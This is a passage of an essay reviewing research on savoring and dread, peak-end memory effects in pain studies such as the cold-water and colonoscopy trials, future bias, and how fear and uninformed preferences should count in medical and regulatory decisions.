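These results show brain activity that behaves like savoring in the model, but they don't measure how much the men enjoyed waiting. Iigaya and colleagues leave open what the savoring term stands for psychologically, and their evidence that good news excited the men is informal comments. The time scale is also very short. In the 2016 study, the fitted discount rate was 4% a second, which would leave a kiss three days away with almost no value. The model may still describe longer waits, but only with very different parameter values.

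A rival explanation is that people simply like to resolve uncertainty. *The neural encoding of information prediction errors during non-instrumental information seeking* reports brain responses to early information that fit either account. Iigaya and colleagues reply that a liking for information would not explain why people want it more when the wait is longer. They also cite an experiment with the same task in which people avoided early news about unpleasant outcomes, as the model predicts if bad news amplifies dread. But in Falk and Zimmermann's experiment, most people wanted to know immediately whether they would get a series of shocks, and amplified dread alone cannot explain that choice.

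If the model is right, savoring should be strongest after unexpected good news and weaker for pleasures people have long taken for granted. People would therefore have more reason to delay a pleasure they have just learned about than to keep delaying one they have expected for months. Iigaya and colleagues predict, for example, that an unexpected prize will motivate people more if there is a moderate delay between announcing it and handing it over, but they have not tested this.

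### Expecting to be better or worse off

Dawson and Johnson looked for savoring and dread on a much larger scale, using 125,026 observations of 13,969 people, about nine per person, from the British Household Panel Survey. The survey asked the same people every year whether they were better off financially than a year ago, worse off or about the same, and which of these they expected for the coming year. They also answered twelve questions about their state of mind, such as whether they had lost sleep over worry. Dawson and Johnson combined these twelve answers into a score from 0 to 36, with higher scores meaning greater well-being.

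They then estimated how a person's well-being differed between years when the person expected a change and years when the person did not. Because this compares people with themselves, permanently cheerful or gloomy people don't distort the result. They made the same comparison for changes that had already happened.

| | Worse off | Better off | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected in the next year | −0.582 | +0.094 | 6.2 |
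| Happened in the past year | −1.063 | +0.519 | 2.05 |

Expecting to be better off measurably raised well-being, but by less than a tenth of a point on a 36-point scale. Expecting to be worse off lowered it about six times as much.

Part of this gap should come from loss aversion. If losing $100 hurts twice as much as gaining $100 pleases, the prospect of the loss should also be about twice as powerful. Dawson and Johnson call any further difference dread aversion, the extent to which dread is a stronger feeling than savoring beyond the fact that losses hurt more than gains please. In their model, for a gain and a loss of equal size:

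dread / savoring = λ × σ

Here λ (lambda) is loss aversion and σ (sigma) is dread aversion. The changes that had already happened give a λ of about 2, and the expected changes give a λ × σ of about 6, so dread aversion is about 3.

Comparing each expectation with the event gives the same result. Expecting to be worse off had 55% of the effect of having become worse off, while expecting to be better off had only 18% of the effect of having become better off.

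### How reliable is the figure of three?

The estimate depends on dividing by a very small number. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of expecting to be better off runs from 0.026 to 0.163. If the other three effects are exactly right, dread aversion could be anywhere from about 1.7 to 11. The data therefore support any particular value much less well than they support the claim that dread is stronger. As a rough check, Hardisty, Frederick and Weber's balanced pairs give 57 divided by 24, or about 2.4.

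Dawson and Johnson acknowledge that their results are correlations. Low mood may cause gloomy expectations, and comparing the same people across years doesn't remove the effect of moods that change from year to year. But good mood may also cause cheerful expectations, so mood would explain the asymmetry only if low mood lowers people's forecasts more than good mood raises them. People may also expect to be better off next year because this year is going badly, which would hide some of their savoring. Dawson and Johnson adjust for people's circumstances in both years, but this cannot capture everything that makes a year bad.

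Nobody knows how large the expected gains and losses were. "Worse off" might mean losing a job and "better off" a small raise. Dividing by the ratio for past changes corrects for this only if expected losses exceed expected gains by the same proportion as past losses exceed past gains. People may also have been more certain of the losses they expected than of the gains.

The well-being questions may also measure dread better than pleasant anticipation. They cover losing sleep over worry, which is close to a description of dread, but a questionnaire designed to detect distress is less likely to pick up the pleasure of looking forward to a raise.

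Barazzetta (2015), in *The asymmetric effect of expectations on subjective well-being*, found the same asymmetry in twelve years of the same survey, so her result supports the calculation but is not independent evidence. She also found that falling short of expectations lowered well-being a good deal, while exceeding them raised it less or not at all. Looking forward to a raise may therefore lower well-being later if the raise is smaller than expected or never comes.

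Dawson and Johnson also found that people whose well-being rose more when they expected gains tended to suffer more when they expected losses, with a correlation of about 0.43. This supports Loewenstein's idea of vividness, since some people seem to feel the future more strongly whether they expect good or bad. It doesn't fit easily with how Frederick and Loewenstein's participants spread out massages and headaches, because those who chose to have the headaches sooner were no more likely to save the massages for later.

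### Does the asymmetry affect choices?

If dread is stronger than savoring, waiting is unpleasant whenever an outcome could be good or bad. Suppose a coin toss in three months will win or lose someone $100, and they have no loss aversion, so a dollar lost counts the same as a dollar gained. If each month of savoring is worth 5% of the gain, then with a 50% chance of winning, savoring adds $7.50 to the toss's value. If dread is twice as strong, it subtracts $15. The wait therefore lowers the toss's value by $7.50, and the person should be willing to swap the delayed toss for an immediate one that wins only $85 or loses $100.

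Dawson and Johnson found that people with a larger gap between dread and savoring were less willing to take risks and less patient, as this reasoning implies. But the differences were small. A person with a gap one standard deviation larger scored about one point lower on a 100-point scale of patience. The scale included statements about healthy eating and being trusted with money, so it measured self-control more than any wish to end an anxious wait. After they accounted for personality and loss aversion, the link with patience remained, but the link with risk was no longer statistically significant.

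In the twenty-event study, people said both how the wait would feel and when they would want the event, which tested the connection more directly. For every event, those who expected a more pleasant wait, or a less unpleasant one, were more willing to have it later. But on average people still wanted all ten good events sooner, including the holiday and the restaurant meal. Savoring seems to make most people less eager to have a pleasure immediately, but not enough to make them prefer to wait.

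Dread offsets the wish to postpone something bad more than pleasant anticipation offsets the wish to have something good sooner. In another study in *Temporal Discounting of Losses*, people considered 12 weeks of better health now as good as 21 weeks of it in a year. But on average they considered 12 weeks of illness now as bad as 12 weeks of it in a year.

Loewenstein's model can include the asymmetry if dread is multiplied by three. With the earlier illustrative numbers, a three-day wait then makes a pleasure about 5% better but a pain about 20% worse. A person should postpone the pain only if they can delay it for more than about 27 days, up from 9.6.

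The evidence therefore supports hurrying pains, more than delaying pleasures, as a response to what people feel while they wait. Someone who asks for the first available dental appointment is probably avoiding some real distress, even if they overestimate it. Delaying a kiss for three days may add very little pleasure, and it leaves people worse off if they feel more impatient than excited.

Delaying a pleasure is not necessarily a mistake, because the few people who want to delay the kiss may be the ones who enjoy waiting. To show that they are wrong to delay it, researchers would have to find that waiting made them no happier than they would otherwise have been.

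## How rising and falling sequences feel and are remembered

Saving the French dinner for last could benefit even someone who gets nothing from looking forward to it, because the dinners might be more enjoyable in that order or leave a better memory. To tell these two benefits apart, researchers need ratings of how people feel at each moment of a series and of how they judge the whole series once it is over. If an improving series scores higher only on the later judgment, people who choose it think better of the experience but don't enjoy it more while it lasts. On the additive theory, that better opinion counts only if it changes how they feel afterward.

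Most of the relevant experiments use pain, for which improvement means that the pain fades.

### Judging a series by two of its moments

Varey and Kahneman (1992) asked people to judge unpleasant episodes that they had not lived through themselves. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) reports that participants read lists of discomfort ratings from 0 to 10, supposedly made every five minutes by someone exposed to a nuisance such as loud drilling. The worst and last ratings, weighted equally, accounted for 94% of the variation in people's judgments, and the length of the episode for only another 3%. People judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although it includes the whole shorter series and five more minutes of discomfort.

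According to what psychologists call the peak-end rule, people judge an episode by roughly averaging its most intense moment and its last one. They therefore judge an improving series more favorably than the same series in reverse, even if the order doesn't change how it feels. A headache with hourly pain levels of 6, 4 and 2 has a peak of 6 and an end of 2, so its score is 4. In reverse order, the peak and end are both 6, so the score is 6, although the headache still contains 12 units of pain. Two dinners worth 10 and 6 score 10 if the better one comes last and 8 if it comes first.

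Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) pooled the results of earlier studies of this rule in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*. They found a large effect that held up across the conditions they compared and was stronger than the effect of an episode's length or trend. But the rule cannot fully explain how people rank series in advance. Loewenstein and Prelec's museum visitors rated weekends in the order 1, 0, 1, 0, 2 above the order 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, even though both have the same best weekend and the same last one.

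### A finger in a vise

Ariely (1998), in *Combining Experiences Over Time*, compared people's ratings of pain as they felt it with their judgments afterward. In his first experiment, 20 people held a heated probe against their forearm for 10 or 14 seconds. In some trials, the temperature moved between 45 and 48 degrees Celsius, and each such pattern had a mirror image that delivered the same heat in reverse. People judged the overall pain as soon as the heat stopped. On average, they rated the patterns that ended hot one standard deviation more painful than their mirror images.

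In the second experiment, 40 people put a finger in a vise. Ariely tightened and loosened it over 10, 20 or 40 seconds, starting from the point where each person began to feel pain. In half of the trials, people moved a cursor to show how much it hurt at each moment. These live ratings closely followed the pressure, whether it was rising or falling. The table shows the judgments people made afterward, on a scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10.

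| | Pain that rose | Pain that fell | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials without live ratings | 58.9 | 48.3 | 10.6 |
| Trials with live ratings | 55.2 | 51.4 | 3.8 |

The live ratings suggest that the order had little effect on how much each moment hurt, though people later strongly favored pain that faded. But Ariely did not compare total live ratings for rising and falling pain, so a small difference in feeling is possible. People may also have used the cursor to report the pressure rather than how much they minded it.

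Rating the pain live removed almost two-thirds of the gap. Ariely thinks people based their later judgment partly on the average of their live ratings. This suggests that much of the preference for fading pain comes from how people sum up an experience when they have no record of it. Ariely leaves open whether rating the pain live changes the memory itself or only the answer people give.

The length of the pain mattered a little. People judged longer pain to be worse when its intensity changed, but length made much less difference when the intensity was constant.

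Researchers have found similar patterns outside the study of pain. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) had people continuously rate their feelings during short plotless films, with subjects ranging from penguins at play to an amputation. People's strongest and final feelings predicted how they judged each film afterward, and seeing a version three times as long made no separate difference. Ziv Carmon and Kahneman found that in a simulated queue, only the final feeling affected people's overall satisfaction.

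There is also slight evidence that improvement can be enjoyable in itself. Loewenstein and Prelec cite an experiment by Hsee and Abelson in which people played a game while their chance of winning rose or fell. Players were more satisfied with the game when their chances rose, especially when they rose quickly. But satisfaction with a whole game could reflect either how much people enjoyed playing it or a tendency to remember it as better than it felt.

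### From seconds to months

These series lasted seconds or minutes, and people experienced each one as a single event. Two dinners on different Fridays are further apart and easier to judge separately. According to *On the making of an experience*, breaking an experience into parts reduces the effect of its pattern on how people judge it overall. Similarly, when Ariely asked people how painful the whole session with the vise had been, their answers were related to the average of their earlier ratings but not to the order of the better and worse trials. He had only one answer from each person, so this is weak evidence.

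The effect of the ending may also fade. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*, published in 2026, cites research in which the peak and the end predicted people's judgments soon afterward but mattered less somewhere between three and seven weeks later. By then, people relied more on what they knew about that kind of event. The paper also cites a study of three national samples in which people judged a day mainly by its average feeling, weighted by time, and largely ignored how it ended.

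The peak-end rule is therefore a better guide to people's memories of an hour at the dentist than to their memories of a month with two dinners. A person who saves the French dinner for last may not enjoy the month more or, after a while, remember it more fondly.

### Ninety seconds in cold water

Kahneman and colleagues tested whether a better ending could lead people to choose more pain. In a short trial, 32 male students at the University of California held one hand in water at 14 degrees Celsius for 60 seconds, which is moderately painful. In a long trial, they held the other hand in water at 14 degrees for 60 seconds and then for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15 degrees. Half had the short trial first. The students rated their discomfort throughout on a scale from 0 to 14.

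After 60 seconds, discomfort was about the same in both trials, at 8.4 and 8.3. During the extra 30 seconds it fell by an average of 2.65 points, so the water was still clearly unpleasant at the end. The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat. Twenty-two of the 32 chose the long one, even though the short one would have minimized their pain.

Students who had felt the improvement were more likely to choose the long trial. Among the 21 whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 chose it, compared with 5 of the 11 who felt little or no relief. In a repeat of the experiment without live ratings, 24 of 37 people also chose the long trial, so the ratings were not responsible for the result.

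Of the 32 students, 17 knew that the long trial had lasted longer, nine noticed no difference and six thought it had been shorter. But on average, the students wrongly said that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall and had been less cold at its coldest. Their choices closely matched which trial they thought had caused less discomfort, but had little to do with which they thought had been longer. One student muttered that the choice didn't seem to make much sense.

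### A gentler end to a colonoscopy

Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tried a similar method on 682 patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube. For a random half of the patients, the doctor left the tip of the tube resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. This was less painful than the rest of the procedure. The patients did not know which group they were in. They rated their pain from 0 to 10 every minute and judged the total discomfort after the drugs had worn off.

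| | Usual ending | Extended ending |
|---|---|---|
| Average pain | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Worst pain | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Pain in the last three minutes | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Length in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Total discomfort, judged afterward | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

Patients who had the extended ending remembered the procedure as about 10% less painful. But the trial doesn't show that patients prefer more pain, because the extended ending did not increase the measured pain. Average pain multiplied by average length was roughly 99 units with the usual ending and 97 with the extended one. Each patient also had only one procedure, so none chose between the two.

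Their memories reflected more than the worst and last moments. The later judgments correlated with average pain (0.56), the worst pain (0.44) and the pain of the last three minutes (0.33). They were nearly unrelated to the length of the procedure (0.10).

Redelmeier and colleagues used billing records to see who had another colonoscopy over the next five years or so. The two groups' return rates, 48% and 53%, could easily differ by chance. After adjustment for earlier colonoscopies, the reason for the examination and what the doctor found, the odds of returning were 41% higher with the extended ending, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 96%. The effect was clearest among patients who were otherwise unlikely to return: 43% of them came back after the extended ending and 32% after the usual one.

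### Is a milder memory worth the pain?

Kahneman and colleagues call the students' choice of the long trial a mistake. They note that no student mentioned any advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile, and they doubt that students would have kept a hand in the slowly warming water after the first minute if someone had offered them a dry towel. On this account, the students chose the trial they remembered as less painful, and their memories were wrong; they were not deliberately accepting more pain now in return for a better memory later.

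Alternatively, the long trial may have been worth choosing even if the students chose it for a bad reason. A milder memory could be less unpleasant to recall and could make the next trial less frightening. Ariely, a former long-term burn patient, applied this argument to removing dressings. Of 18 staff at a burn center, 89% thought patients would remember less pain if it was more intense but shorter. Ariely instead recommends removing dressings slowly and steadily, because a patient who faces the same treatment again will approach it with fear based on the last one.

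Whether the extra pain is worthwhile depends on how much later distress it prevents. In the cold-water experiment, discomfort fell from about 8.3 to 5.7 during the extra 30 seconds. If it fell steadily, it averaged about 7, so the extra half minute added 3.5 units of discomfort, where one unit is one point for one minute. Suppose that remembering the long trial is one point less unpleasant than remembering the short one. A person would then have to spend three and a half minutes remembering it to offset the extra discomfort, or 21 recollections of ten seconds each. If the difference is only a tenth of a point, they would need 210 recollections, and few people are likely to think about the experiment that often.

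Less dread would make up for the extra pain sooner. The students had about seven minutes between trials. If a milder memory made that wait half a point less unpleasant throughout, it would reduce the total by 3.5 units, exactly as much as the extra 30 seconds added. But the students spent the wait filling in a personality questionnaire, which may have kept their minds off the water.

The same arithmetic is more favorable for a colonoscopy. An ending that adds three minutes at a pain level of 1.7 on the ten-point scale adds about 5 point-minutes of pain. If it makes the memory half a point less unpleasant, about ten minutes of remembering over the patient's life would offset that pain. In the trial, however, the half-point difference was in how bad patients said the procedure had been, not in how bad they felt when they remembered it. A person can calmly judge that an examination was awful.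 If the difference in feeling is only a tenth as large, offsetting the added pain would take about 100 minutes of remembering.

Remembering a procedure as less unpleasant may also lead people to make better decisions. Among colonoscopy patients who were otherwise unlikely to return, one more returned for every nine who had the extended ending. At about 5 units each, those nine endings would add about 46 units of pain, less than half of what an average colonoscopy involves. That could be worthwhile if the extra examination catches a cancer early, though not every patient needs a second one. The benefit would then be better health, whether or not anyone feels distress when remembering the first examination.

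Kahneman and colleagues expect that few patients would agree in advance to extra pain just to have a better memory of a procedure, but that most who had experienced both versions would choose to repeat the longer one. It is unclear which preference a doctor should follow. The philosopher John Broome examined this dilemma in *More pain or less?* (1996).

### Parfit's hospital

The calculations so far give a minute of distress the same weight whether it comes from pain or from memory. People may weigh the two differently, and how they weigh them may depend on whether the pain is still to come. The philosopher Derek Parfit illustrated the issue of timing with a case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

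Parfit imagined a patient who needs an operation without anesthetic, after which the hospital gives a drug that makes patients forget the pain. The patient wakes up and cannot remember whether he has had the operation. His nurse knows only that he is either the patient who had a ten-hour operation yesterday or the one who will have a one-hour operation tomorrow. Parfit thought that people in this position would hope to have had the ten-hour operation, even though their lives would then contain nine more hours of agony. Philosophers call this preference for having pain behind us and pleasure ahead of us "future bias."

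The drug removes memory from the case. Parfit wanted to isolate the effect of pain being in the past, and he thought painful memories would be an irrelevant complication. Without the drug, someone might prefer the shorter operation tomorrow to avoid living with memories of ten hours of pain.

*Discounting past experience and the utility of memory* (Shardlow, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 test of this by Ruth Lee and others. When people imagined that they would never recover their memories, most hoped for ten painful events in the past rather than one in the future, as Parfit would expect. When they imagined that the memories would soon return, they had no clear preference. The prospect of remembering the pain therefore mattered to some people. But the options differed in timing and amount of pain, so the answers do not show how much people would give up to avoid the memory alone.

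### An hour to remember or ten to forget

Shardlow and colleagues kept the timing the same and asked 325 adults to imagine having one of two forms of an invented brain disease. One form required an hour of intensely painful radiation that the patient would remember from the next morning on, and the other required ten hours that the patient would never remember. The treatments worked equally well and had no other ill effects.

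Some people imagined that the treatment was still to come, and others that it had just finished and they could not yet remember which one they had received. Within each group, some said which news they hoped to hear, and the rest said which patient they would rather be. The table shows how many chose the ten forgotten hours.

| | Treatment still to come | Treatment already over |
|---|---|---|
| News they hoped to hear | 11 of 79 (14%) | 33 of 81 (41%) |
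| Patient they would rather be | 8 of 84 (10%) | 22 of 81 (27%) |

When the treatment was still to come, someone who added up all the future distress would choose the ten hours only if remembering the single hour would be at least as bad as nine more hours of radiation. Even someone who thought the memory was as bad as five hours of radiation would choose the remembered hour. People may also have expected to dread ten hours more than one. The low percentages therefore show that few people gave memory an enormous weight, but they do not show that people gave it little weight.

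About three times as many people chose the forgotten hours when the treatment was over as before it began. They may not have expected the memory to be any worse. If past pain matters less to them than future pain, the nine extra hours no longer count for much, while the memory still lies ahead. Alternatively, people facing a treatment may concentrate on getting through it and neglect what they will remember. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

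### When would people switch?

In a second experiment, Shardlow and colleagues asked 89 other adults which news they hoped to hear about a treatment that was already over, with "no preference" as an option. Of these, 42 preferred the remembered hour, 29 the ten forgotten hours, and 18 had no preference. People with a preference then said how much longer their preferred treatment would have to be before they switched to the other.

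| Initial preference | Switched after a small increase | Switched only at the maximum | Never switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| One remembered hour | 12%, at 2 hours | About 25%, at 10 hours | About 25% |
| Ten forgotten hours | About 60%, by 25 hours | About 5%, at 100 hours | About 25% |

If people counted past pain in full, these switching points show how much weight they gave to memory. Someone who switched when the remembered treatment reached four hours would be treating the memory of those four hours as equivalent to six hours of pain. For the quarter who switched only at ten hours, memory mattered only as a tiebreaker between equally long treatments.

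The quarter who never switched would rather have ten hours of pain they remember than ten hours they forget. Unpleasant memories cannot explain this preference. Some people seem to value remembering their lives, and 6 of the 42 who chose the remembered hour said they would rather not forget parts of their life, even bad ones. Others may simply distrust a gap in their memory.

Most of the people who preferred the forgotten hours gave up that preference once the treatment was about twice as long, so past pain still mattered to them. Only those who never switched, about 8% of all 89 people, could plausibly have given past pain no weight.

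Even among the 29 who preferred to forget, only some did so mainly to avoid unpleasant memories. Ten said pain they could not remember had in some sense not happened to them, and seven said it was over and done with. Twelve said the forgotten hours were less unpleasant than the remembered one, eight of them because lasting memories would be worse than more hours of forgotten pain. People picked these reasons from a list, so the reasons may not reflect how they decided.

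### How often do people relive the past?

People make several judgments at once when they answer a question about an invented disease. One person may imagine being haunted by the radiation every night for years, while another imagines an occasional twinge. If the first chooses to forget and the second doesn't, they may disagree only about how often and how strongly the memory would return, not about how much such distress matters. Shardlow and colleagues acknowledge that a memory's effect on well-being depends on both its frequency and its intensity. They also found no link between people's choices and the worst pain those people had ever felt.

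People asked about a painful memory probably overestimate how often it would return, because of the focusing illusion. Participants had no way to correct this error during the experiment, since none of them had the treatment or lived with the memory of it.

Real choices provide better evidence that some memories are worth having. Shardlow and colleagues cite an experiment in which people gave up money to spend time recalling happy events instead of neutral ones. They also cite research in which people passed up pleasant experiences to protect the good memories they already had. However, these findings concern pleasures that people deliberately recall, not pains that come back uninvited.

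For a direct test, researchers could use Kumar and colleagues' random phone prompts with patients in the months after a colonoscopy. They could compare patients who had the usual ending with those who had a longer, gentler one to see whether the milder memory ever reduces later distress by the five units needed to offset three extra minutes of pain.

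## Should dread and savoring count if they are felt?

If people do suffer while they wait for a colonoscopy or remember one, patients deciding for themselves can give that suffering whatever weight they like. But a doctor, parent or official acting for someone else has to decide whether it should count at all. That decision is hardest when the person is afraid of something that poses no real danger.

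### The water in Happyville

In *Trouble in Happyville*, Portney (1992) asked readers to imagine being the director of environmental protection in a town of 1,000 adults. The drinking water contains a natural substance that every resident thinks may be causing the town's above-average cancer rate. Each of them would pay $1,000 a year to have it removed. The world's ten best risk assessors, including several who work for a campaign against environmental cancer, find no sign that the substance causes cancer, even at much higher doses. The director has explained this repeatedly and skillfully, but the residents distrust all government officials and are still frightened. Portney asked whether the annual benefits of removing the substance are $1 million, zero or something in between.

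Economists generally measure a benefit by what people are willing to pay for it, so the answer is $1 million. Law & Liberty's *Can Behavioral Economics Justify the Unbound Regulator?* quotes Dudley and Mannix, who defend this approach. They argue that an honest analysis reports what consumers think, not what a regulator believes they should think. In their view, a government has no more right to correct people's preferences than to change an election result because the voters were biased.

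The answer is zero if only informed preferences count, meaning those a person would keep if they knew the relevant facts. The residents want the treatment because they want to avoid cancer, and it will not prevent any. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has similarly suggested that people's judgments about risk deserve respect as long as they are reflective and informed.

But uninformed fear still hurts, and a resident who lies awake worrying about harmless water loses as much sleep as one whose water is poisoned. Johansson-Stenman (2003), in *Should policy be concerned with objective or subjective risks?*, argues that policy should aim at people's welfare rather than their preferences, which sometimes means overruling them. However, he counts the mental suffering that comes with a perceived risk, even if people exaggerate the risk. On this approach, the benefits in Happyville are probably between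 zero and $1 million, because each resident's $1,000 covers both protection from cancer, which the treatment cannot provide, and relief from fear, which it might.

Supporters of informed preferences can accept part of this. A resident who knew the facts would not be afraid and would not need relief. But we could also ask that informed resident what they would want if they were going to stay frightened whatever anyone told them. They might pay something to sleep better, though still nothing to prevent an imaginary cancer. The two versions of the test give different results whenever people stay afraid after seeing evidence that their fear is unfounded.

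### The price of a day of fear

Adler (2004), in *Fear Assessment*, proposes a way to price fear in cost-benefit analyses. American safety and environmental agencies count deaths, illnesses and injuries in these analyses but almost never count fear. Adler finds this puzzling, because fear makes people worse off and the hazards these agencies regulate are often the ones people fear. Economists have written a great deal about pricing other intangibles, such as wilderness and good visibility, but almost nothing about pricing fear.

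Adler would treat fear like a headache or a cough. Analysts would predict how many days of fear a regulation would prevent and multiply that number by a standard price per day. They would set the price by asking people what they would pay to avoid such a day.

If every resident of Happyville is afraid every day, removing the substance could prevent up to 365,000 fear-days a year. At an illustrative value of $1 per fear-day, the benefits would be $365,000 a year. They would reach $1 million at $2.74 per fear-day, or at about $19 if residents worry about the water only one day a week. The result therefore depends on how often people are afraid, which their willingness to pay does not show.

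The case for treatment also depends on whether it would reassure anyone. People who distrust officials about the contaminant may distrust them just as much when they announce that the water is clean. In that case, the town would pay for the equipment and those residents would still be afraid.

The interviews also have problems. People asked to price a day of fear must separate the fear from the danger itself, which few are used to doing. Their answers may also depend on the form of the question, as they did when Frederick and Loewenstein asked people about eating ketchup. And once fear has an official price, anyone who wants a regulation can strengthen the case for it by frightening people. A company that sells water filters, for example, could raise the estimated benefits of filtering with advertisements that make people afraid of their water.

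Portney's second question concerns who should pay. Suppose a company had put the substance in the water and a survey had produced the figure of $1,000 per person. He asked whether readers who put the benefits at $1 million would also support $1 million in damages against the company. Someone could consistently refuse, because how bad the fear is for the residents doesn't determine whether the company is responsible for a fear that no evidence supports.

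An official who cares only about the facts may also have reason to clean the water. Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Regulation in Happyville*, compare a populist director, who goes by the citizens' beliefs, with a paternalistic one, who goes by his own. The populist invests in the treatment, and the paternalist may too, because frightened people act on their fears, for example by buying bottled water they don't need. Treating the supply could prevent that waste if it reassured them. Johansson-Stenman (2008), in *Mad cows, terrorism and junk food*, likewise gives perceived risk a role in policy, because fear is unpleasant and because policy may have to adjust for mistaken beliefs.

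### Moving the event, correcting the belief or saying nothing

Treating the water removes the supposed danger. When an event is unavoidable, the three main ways to relieve the dread of it are to move the event, correct the belief behind the dread, or keep the person ignorant of what is coming.

Suppose a patient needs a half-hour operation under local anesthetic. Her usual surgeon can operate in four weeks, with pain averaging 4 out of 10. Another clinic can operate tomorrow, but with a weaker anesthetic and pain averaging 7. The delay would not affect her health. A relative has wrongly told her that the operation is agony wherever she has it, so she would worry for ten minutes a day at 3 out of 10. If she knew the truth, she would worry for only two minutes a day at 1 out of 10. The table adds up her worry and pain, multiplying each rating by its duration in minutes.

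| What the doctor does | Worry | Pain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the date and leaves her belief alone | 840 | 120 | 960 |
| Moves the operation to tomorrow | 30 | 210 | 240 |
| Keeps the date and corrects her belief | 56 | 120 | 176 |
| Says nothing about the date until the day before, then corrects her belief | 2 | 120 | 122 |

The patient asks to have the operation tomorrow because she thinks the pain will be the same either way and wants to stop worrying. A doctor who respects actual preferences moves the operation. A doctor who respects informed preferences corrects her belief first. Once she knows the truth, she has good reason to wait, since having the operation tomorrow would then score 212 and waiting scores 176. A doctor who only adds up feelings leaves her belief uncorrected for four weeks.

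This last recommendation will trouble many people, because it counts the patient's wish to know about her own operation only as far as it affects her feelings. Someone who adds up feelings can reply that secrecy has harms the table omits. The patient would have only a day to arrange time off work. If she discovered that the doctor had known the date for a month, she might wonder what else he was hiding. Another 18 minutes of worry at 3 out of 10 would cancel the whole advantage of secrecy over telling her at once. But this reply makes honesty depend on the patient's chance of finding out, so a doctor who was sure of keeping the secret would have no reason to be honest.

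The informed-preference view has its own difficulty if the explanation fails. Suppose the patient trusts her relative more than her doctor and keeps worrying. If the doctor keeps the later date because a well-informed patient would want it, the patient suffers 960 units instead of 240. She avoids three extra points of pain for half an hour but endures four weeks of dread. The more flexible version of the view avoids this result, because a patient who knew she would stay frightened would choose tomorrow, even if she also knew the fear was groundless.

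Before moving the date, the doctor could look for other ways to relieve the patient's worry. *Exposure Therapy*, a blog post about exaggerated fears, points out that many people are still extremely afraid after they accept the facts. It recommends exposure therapy, which psychologists use for severe anxiety. A distracting activity may also help, since one made Falk and Zimmermann's participants more willing to wait for news about shocks. If half an hour of such help reduced the patient's worry to what it would be if she knew the truth, she could keep the later date and the better anesthetic.

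People may also dread the news itself. In a University of Bath announcement of his research with Johnson, Dawson suggests that people may put off medical screening when the results take a long time to arrive. This is a conjecture, since their survey data concern money rather than health. If it is right, a clinic could relieve the dread by reporting results sooner, without deceiving anyone or making the examination more painful.

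### People who would rather not know

Keeping someone ignorant is less troubling if they chose it. A patient can ask her doctor not to tell her the date of a procedure until the day before, and people at risk of a disease can decline a test. In Caplin and Leahy's theory, declining is reasonable if not knowing causes less distress than the results would cause on average.

Huntington disease, an inherited brain disease that gradually impairs movement and thought, is an extreme case. It usually starts between the ages of 30 and 50, and patients die about 20 years later. Someone with an affected parent has a 50% chance of having inherited the mutation, and everyone who has it eventually develops the disease. Since 1993 a blood test has been able to detect the mutation, but there is no cure.

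Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, used data on 1,001 at-risk people in the United States and Canada who had not taken the test when they joined the study. Over ten years, about 7% of those still uncertain took it, and only about 5% did so before showing any signs of the disease.

The price of the test explains little of this. The laboratory charges $200 to $300, and a consultation might double the total. When Oster and colleagues examined participants' reasons for not being tested, 60% rated a preference for living with uncertainty as important, while only 20% rated the financial cost as important and 8% the time it takes. Some people also avoid free information about conditions that doctors can treat. In Rebecca Thornton's study in Malawi, 20% of participants did not collect their HIV results even though they would have been paid to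 do so.

An informed-preference test is hard to apply here, because telling people whether they carry the mutation takes away the ignorance they wanted to keep. A fairer test is whether they would decline to find out if they understood their odds, what they could do with the result, and how people tend to feel after good and bad news. Many of the 60% may pass this test.

Others may not, because they misjudged their odds. Examiners assessed the participants for signs of the disease at each visit but did not share their findings. Untested people whose signs the examiner considered unmistakable put their own risk at 52% on average, and 11% of them said there was no chance that they carried the mutation. In 2016 Oster and colleagues corrected their comparison of these beliefs with the actual risk. After the correction, people with few symptoms judged their risk accurately, while those with more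 advanced symptoms were too optimistic, though less so than the original figure had indicated.

The people with advanced symptoms may not have chosen their optimism. Klinowski and Paulsen (2013), in *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*, point out that the disease can damage brain areas needed to recognize one's own impairments. Patients consistently underestimate their own difficulties but can rate other people's accurately. In a study of people who already knew they carried the mutation, half of those who developed visible symptoms did not notice them at first. Wishful thinking about the test result cannot explain this, since they had already received it.

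Those who didn't notice their symptoms were also less likely to report depression. Someone who counts only feelings would see this as a reason to leave them alone. But their families still have to plan their care, and treatment may come late if nobody recognizes the symptoms. Klinowski and Paulsen therefore think early testing may be especially valuable to relatives and caregivers. They also warn against assuming that people at risk of HIV or cancer would be as slow to revise their beliefs, since those conditions don't involve this kind of impairment.

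People's statements in advance are not a reliable guide either. Oster and colleagues note that people are considerably more willing to take a genetic test when the offer is hypothetical. They may see the value of knowing when they are calm and lose their nerve later, or they may discover how much they dislike the idea only when the test is real. A doctor who wants to follow the patient's considered preference has to decide which of these happened.

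### If dread counts, does false hope count too?

Untested people in the Huntington study mostly lived as if they were healthy. For example, they retired at the same rate as people who were sure they did not carry the mutation. People who were sure they carried it were more than twice as likely to retire, so a 50% risk might be expected to put untested people somewhere in between.

Oster and colleagues explain this with a version of Brunnermeier and Parker's model of chosen optimism. A person first decides whether to take the test, then makes plans while looking forward to the future, and finally learns the truth. Untested people can believe what they like but must plan accordingly, whereas tested people have to believe the result. A healthy life with the right plans is worth 1, and a life with the disease and the right plans is worth 0. For someone who would otherwise believe they were healthy:

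value of the test = p × (Ω − δ) − C

Here p is the chance of carrying the mutation, C is the cost of the test, Ω (omega) is the loss from having the wrong plans if the disease comes, and δ (delta) is the weight of anticipation compared with the life that follows. If δ is larger than Ω, the person is better off without the test, even if it is free.

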